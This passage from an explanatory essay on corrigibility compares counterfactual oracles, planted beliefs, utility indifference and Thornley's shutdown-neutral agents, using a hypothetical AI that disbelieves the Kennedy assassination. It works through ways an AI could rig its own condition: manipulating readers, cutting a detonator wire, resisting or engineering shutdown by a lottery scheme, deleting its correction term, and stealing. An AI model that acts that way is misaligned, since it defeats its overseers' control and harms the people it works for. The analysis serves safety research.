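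Armstrong explains that the noisy wire is meant to let the oracle suppose its message goes unread, which changes what it expects of the future but not what it believes about the past. If the oracle had to suppose instead that its operators had lost interest, it would draw many conclusions about them. If random noise erased the message, everything up to that moment could be just as it seems. In the Kennedy case, by contrast, supposing that nobody assassinated him changes the past and leaves the future much the same. Armstrong warns that the oracle design fails if the oracle can see through the supposed randomness, since an erasure would then imply that something earlier was different.

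The reply works well against a leak but less well against copies. Suppose operators run two identical oracles on the same question, each with an independent 1% chance of erasure. If the first oracle's message is erased, people will almost certainly read the second's, which is identical. So an oracle that takes account of its control over copies, as functional decision theory recommends, already has a reason to manipulate its readers before anyone has read anything. Switching it off promptly wouldn't help. The operators would have to make sure no copy was answering the same question.

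An oracle that kept running after people had read its message would be in the Kennedy AI's position. It would have the same motive to change a past event, in this case the fact that its message wasn't erased. Resetting the oracle prevents this too. But Armstrong accepts that operators may not be able to reset other kinds of agent, which might then have to carry on like his Kennedy denier. For example, an AI that manages a power grid for years will see a lot of evidence about whether its condition holds.

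### Planting the belief instead

A designer could try to make the AI believe that the condition holds. If this worked perfectly, the AI would already be certain of the condition and so would have no motive to influence it, like the agent with a prior of zero for the assassination.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives three reasons to avoid this approach, using the example of an AI that falsely believes nobody can shut it down. Planting the belief reliably might be difficult. The AI might discover the truth once it is in use. And if it doesn't, it might distort its other beliefs to fit, perhaps by devising new laws of physics under which shutdown is impossible.

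A designer who tries to keep the AI from discovering the truth makes the distortion worse. If the AI gives the planted belief a probability of 99.9999%, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. Six independent observations that each favour the truth by ten to one make the odds even, and three more make the AI 99.9% sure of the truth. Only a probability of exactly one would stay unchanged whatever the evidence, and an AI with that much confidence reasons like the Kennedy denier. The conditional utility function avoids both problems, since the AI can know everything about the arrangement and still behave as intended. Its drawback is that an AI with accurate beliefs knows the condition is probably false, so it has something to gain by making it true.

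### Choosing an event that the AI cannot influence

The motive disappears if the AI's utility depends on an unriggable event. *False thermodynamic miracles* assumes from the start that the AI can neither cause a miracle nor make one more likely, but notes that this may require a careful definition of what counts as a miracle.

The discussion of the post shows how easily a designer could choose the wrong event. Armstrong suggested putting explosives inside an AI and making it care only about worlds where they never detonate, so that it would ignore the threat. A reader pointed out that if the AI cared about all worlds without an explosion, it would try hard to stop anyone from pressing the detonator button. Armstrong answered by narrowing the condition to worlds where a particular wire in the detonator fails to carry the signal. The AI then has no need to guard the button, because pressing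 it does nothing in the worlds the AI cares about. The AI would still have a motive to cut the wire if it could.

A past event seems safer, because nobody can tamper with it by ordinary means. Suppose the designer tosses a coin, seals the result in a box, and makes the AI's utility vary only in worlds where the coin landed heads. By the Kennedy argument, this may not be enough, because the AI must also be certain that it can't influence the toss. But a small doubt does little harm while p is 1/2. If δ is 10⁻¹², the AI would give up at most about two trillionths of its stake to change the result. The Kennedy AI would give up 99.9% for the same δ, because the evidence has reduced its p to 10⁻¹⁵. The sealed coin is therefore a good choice as long as the box stays shut. If the AI looks inside and finds tails, p drops sharply and the AI becomes motivated to change the result.

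This gives the designer two rules: the event should have a substantial probability, and the AI should not learn the outcome. A counterfactual oracle with a 1% chance of erasure satisfies both. If δ is 10⁻¹², it would give up only about one part in ten billion of its stake. The noisy wire breaks the first rule. If a miracle has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, an AI that thought it had a 10⁻²⁰ chance of nudging the gas would sacrifice nearly everything to try, even before anyone sent the signal.

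Raising the chance of erasure means that people see fewer of the oracle's answers. At 1%, they miss about one in a hundred. But making erasures rarer slows the oracle's learning, because it learns only from them. Learning from 5,000 erasures takes about half a million questions at a 1% chance, and about five billion at one in a million. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its planning world, the imaginary world in which it works out its answer. People can then read every answer, and the oracle has no real erasure to bring about.

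### Cancelling the gain

If the designer can't find an unriggable event, a corrective term can cancel whatever the AI would gain by influencing a riggable one. Researchers developed this technique, called utility indifference, for AIs with a shutdown button. The AI is supposed to maximise an ordinary utility function u until somebody presses the button, and then a different one, v, which makes it shut down safely. Without the corrective term, the AI would keep people from pressing the button if it expected more utility from u, and would press it itself if it expected more from v.

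Let s be 0 if nobody gives the shutdown command and 1 if somebody does. The corrected utility U is

u, if s = 0

v − E[v | s = 1] + E[u | s = 0], if s = 1

where E[ ] is the expected value given the AI's first action. If somebody gives the command, the correction takes away what the AI expected from v and replaces it with what it expected from u without the command. The expected value of U is then E[u | s = 0] whether or not the command comes, and so

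E[U] = P(s = 0) × E[u | s = 0] + P(s = 1) × E[u | s = 0] = E[u | s = 0]

The probability of the command no longer affects the AI's calculation, so the AI gains nothing merely by making the command more or less likely. But Benja Fallenstein, whose analysis Armstrong and O'Rourke cite, showed that the AI can still gain by controlling the circumstances in which the command comes. It now ranks its actions by how well they turn out if the button is not pressed. Suppose it buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. If the button is not pressed, the ticket must have won, so the AI values the plan as highly as a certain win. With one chance in ten million of a prize worth 1,000, the AI rates the plan at 1,000 and prefers it to honest work worth 10. The ticket will almost certainly lose, and the device will then shut the AI down.

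Fallenstein says the AI acts as if it had an "infinite improbability drive" that could make any unlikely event happen, as long as the AI arranged to be shut down if the event didn't happen.

Armstrong's original proposal was harder to exploit because it included a random event. In Fallenstein's model of it, the AI switches to v only if somebody presses the button and a signal x gets through. The signal has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of failing. Fallenstein found no way to build the drive if the AI can't influence x, though there is no proof that none exists. But this AI acts as though the signal will never get through. It could promise a businessperson that it will have its own button pressed, then bet everything it owns that the signal will fail, in return for ten times as much if it does. The businessperson has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of losing, so the AI will almost certainly lose everything.

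The Kennedy AI could have a corrective term too. The designer would replace the constant c with what the chosen plan is expected to achieve in N-worlds, so that the AI maximises E[u | N]. If the ordinary plan achieves 60 in N-worlds and the influence plan achieves 30, the AI chooses the ordinary plan, no matter how much the influence plan would raise P(N).

This doesn't remove the motive completely, because a rescue also changes which worlds count as N-worlds. Under the influence plan,

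E[u | N] = (p × value if faked + δ × value if undone) / (p + δ)

When δ is a thousand times p, this is almost exactly the value of a world in which the AI undid the assassination. If such a world is worth 100, perhaps because the machine that reached 1963 has other uses, the influence plan is worth nearly 100, more than the ordinary plan's 60. The corrected AI no longer cares how probable N is, but it still cares how good the average N-world is, and it can raise that average by adding better N-worlds. The correction therefore works only if a rescue would leave the world worse than the AI could have made it if somebody had faked the assassination. That is plausible if the rescue uses up a lot of resources.

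Armstrong and O'Rourke use similar corrections to move an agent from one reward to another at a set time. For example, when the wristband robot leaves the door for the bar, the correction cancels whatever the robot stood to gain at the bar from handing out extra wristbands. They add that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its own correction, so it has no reason to keep the correction intact. They suggest fixing this by making the correction very slightly incomplete.

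### Rewarding what would have happened

In their paper on indifference methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose changing the event itself. The uncorrected robot nearly doubles its reward, from 149/300 to 99/100 of a point per guest, by controlling who has a wristband.

A policy counterfactual makes the reward depend on what would have happened if the robot had followed a fixed default policy. In the example, the default is always to ask for ID, which would give wristbands to exactly the guests who are old enough. The robot gains a point for serving a guest who would have had a wristband under that policy, and loses a point for serving one who wouldn't. Its actions at the door can't change which guests these are. If it serves only the guests it believes are old enough, it averages 50/300 of a point by giving wristbands to those who look old enough and 49/300 by giving them to everybody,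 because wristbands given to underage guests now bring only penalties. The robot never has to follow the default policy itself, which would lose it a point per guest under the original rewards.

The same change would work for the Kennedy AI. Let Y be the proposition that nobody would have assassinated Kennedy if the AI had done nothing, and let the AI's utility vary only in worlds where Y is true. If the AI rescued him, he would otherwise have died, so Y is false and the world is worth c. The AI therefore gains nothing from a rescue and goes back to preparing for a faked assassination. This also deals with the perverse possibility that Kennedy survives only if the AI does nothing, because Y would then be true whatever the AI actually did.

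The designer has to define "doing nothing" exactly, and the AI has to work out what would have happened if it had done nothing, which may be hard if its existence has already affected a great deal. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof that Y is unriggable also assumes an initial state that no policy can affect, so it doesn't cover an AI that suspects its actions can affect that state.

A policy counterfactual doesn't remove an evidential AI's motive either. In the earlier example, broadcasting Kennedy's campaign song was evidence that conspirators had hidden him in 1963. They would have hidden him without the AI's help, so the broadcast is equally good evidence for Y, and the AI still has a motive to make it.

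Policy counterfactuals also don't help if people want a real event, such as a shutdown command, to control the AI. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead propose a causal counterfactual, which bases the reward on cases where something outside the AI's control settles the event. The robot's reward at the bar would then depend only on the one guest in a hundred whom a human checks. It gains a point for serving a checked guest with valid ID and loses one for serving a checked guest without it. The robot can't choose which guests the human checks and usually can't tell which ones were checked, so at the bar it serves everyone with a wristband and nobody else. It has no reason to hand out extra wristbands at the door, because they don't change which of the checked guests have valid ID. The drawback is that 99 guests in 100 contribute nothing to its reward at the bar.

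### Ignoring the probabilities

Thornley proposes changing the AI's preferences instead of the event. To create agents that don't resist shutdown, Thornley suggests training them to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent might prefer a long life with ten paperclips to an equally long one with nine, but it would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contained. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so having no preference means choosing at random. The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and it has worked on simple agents.

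Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. It adds up how well a plan does given each length, without weighting each result by how likely the plan makes that length. In one example, an agent can either allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of resources resisting it.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum that ignores the chances |
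| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 2 |

An ordinary paperclip maximiser would resist, since it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether its life is short or long, and it gives no weight to the higher chance of a long life.

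Thornley notes that similar conditions could be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. For the Kennedy AI, the contexts would be worlds where somebody assassinated Kennedy and worlds where nobody did. If the AI ignored how probable each context is, it would place no value on a thousandfold increase in P(N) and would not halve its stake to get one.

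Because every assassination world is worth c, this AI would maximise E[u | N] plus a constant, as it would with the corrective term. It therefore has the same remaining weakness, and would still attempt a rescue if rescued worlds were better than the N-worlds it already had. Thornley discusses a version of this problem under the name "managing the news". An agent expects either a poor result and a late shutdown, or a probable early shutdown with a small chance of earning $3 more. If it builds a robot in advance to prevent the early shutdown in the second case, its average earnings given a late shutdown rise from $2.50 to $3.33, so it builds the robot. If the robot costs a dollar, the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such costs to prevent most of these schemes in practice.

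The proposal has one advantage for a designer who wants effective disbelief. An ordinary Kennedy AI loses its disbelief if it cares even slightly about the assassination worlds, because they are so much more probable. If the agent ignores these probabilities, the designer can weight the two kinds of world freely. With a weight of 999 on N-worlds and 1 on the others, the agent would act as though N had a probability of 99.9%, however much evidence it saw against N. Because it would still give the other worlds some weight, it could refuse to use a device that destroyed the Earth in every world where Kennedy died.

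Thornley acknowledges that agents of this kind are reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by honest work or $2 by theft, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down early. Theft raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99%, which cuts the user's expected gain from about $100 to about $3. The agent steals anyway, because theft brings in an extra dollar whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down, since it won't resist, and retrain it to care about not stealing.

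That answer is less reassuring when the event is an assassination. On the morning of the motorcade, an AI that ignored the probability of N would send the Secret Service home if doing so saved a dollar it could use well in the worlds where Kennedy survived.
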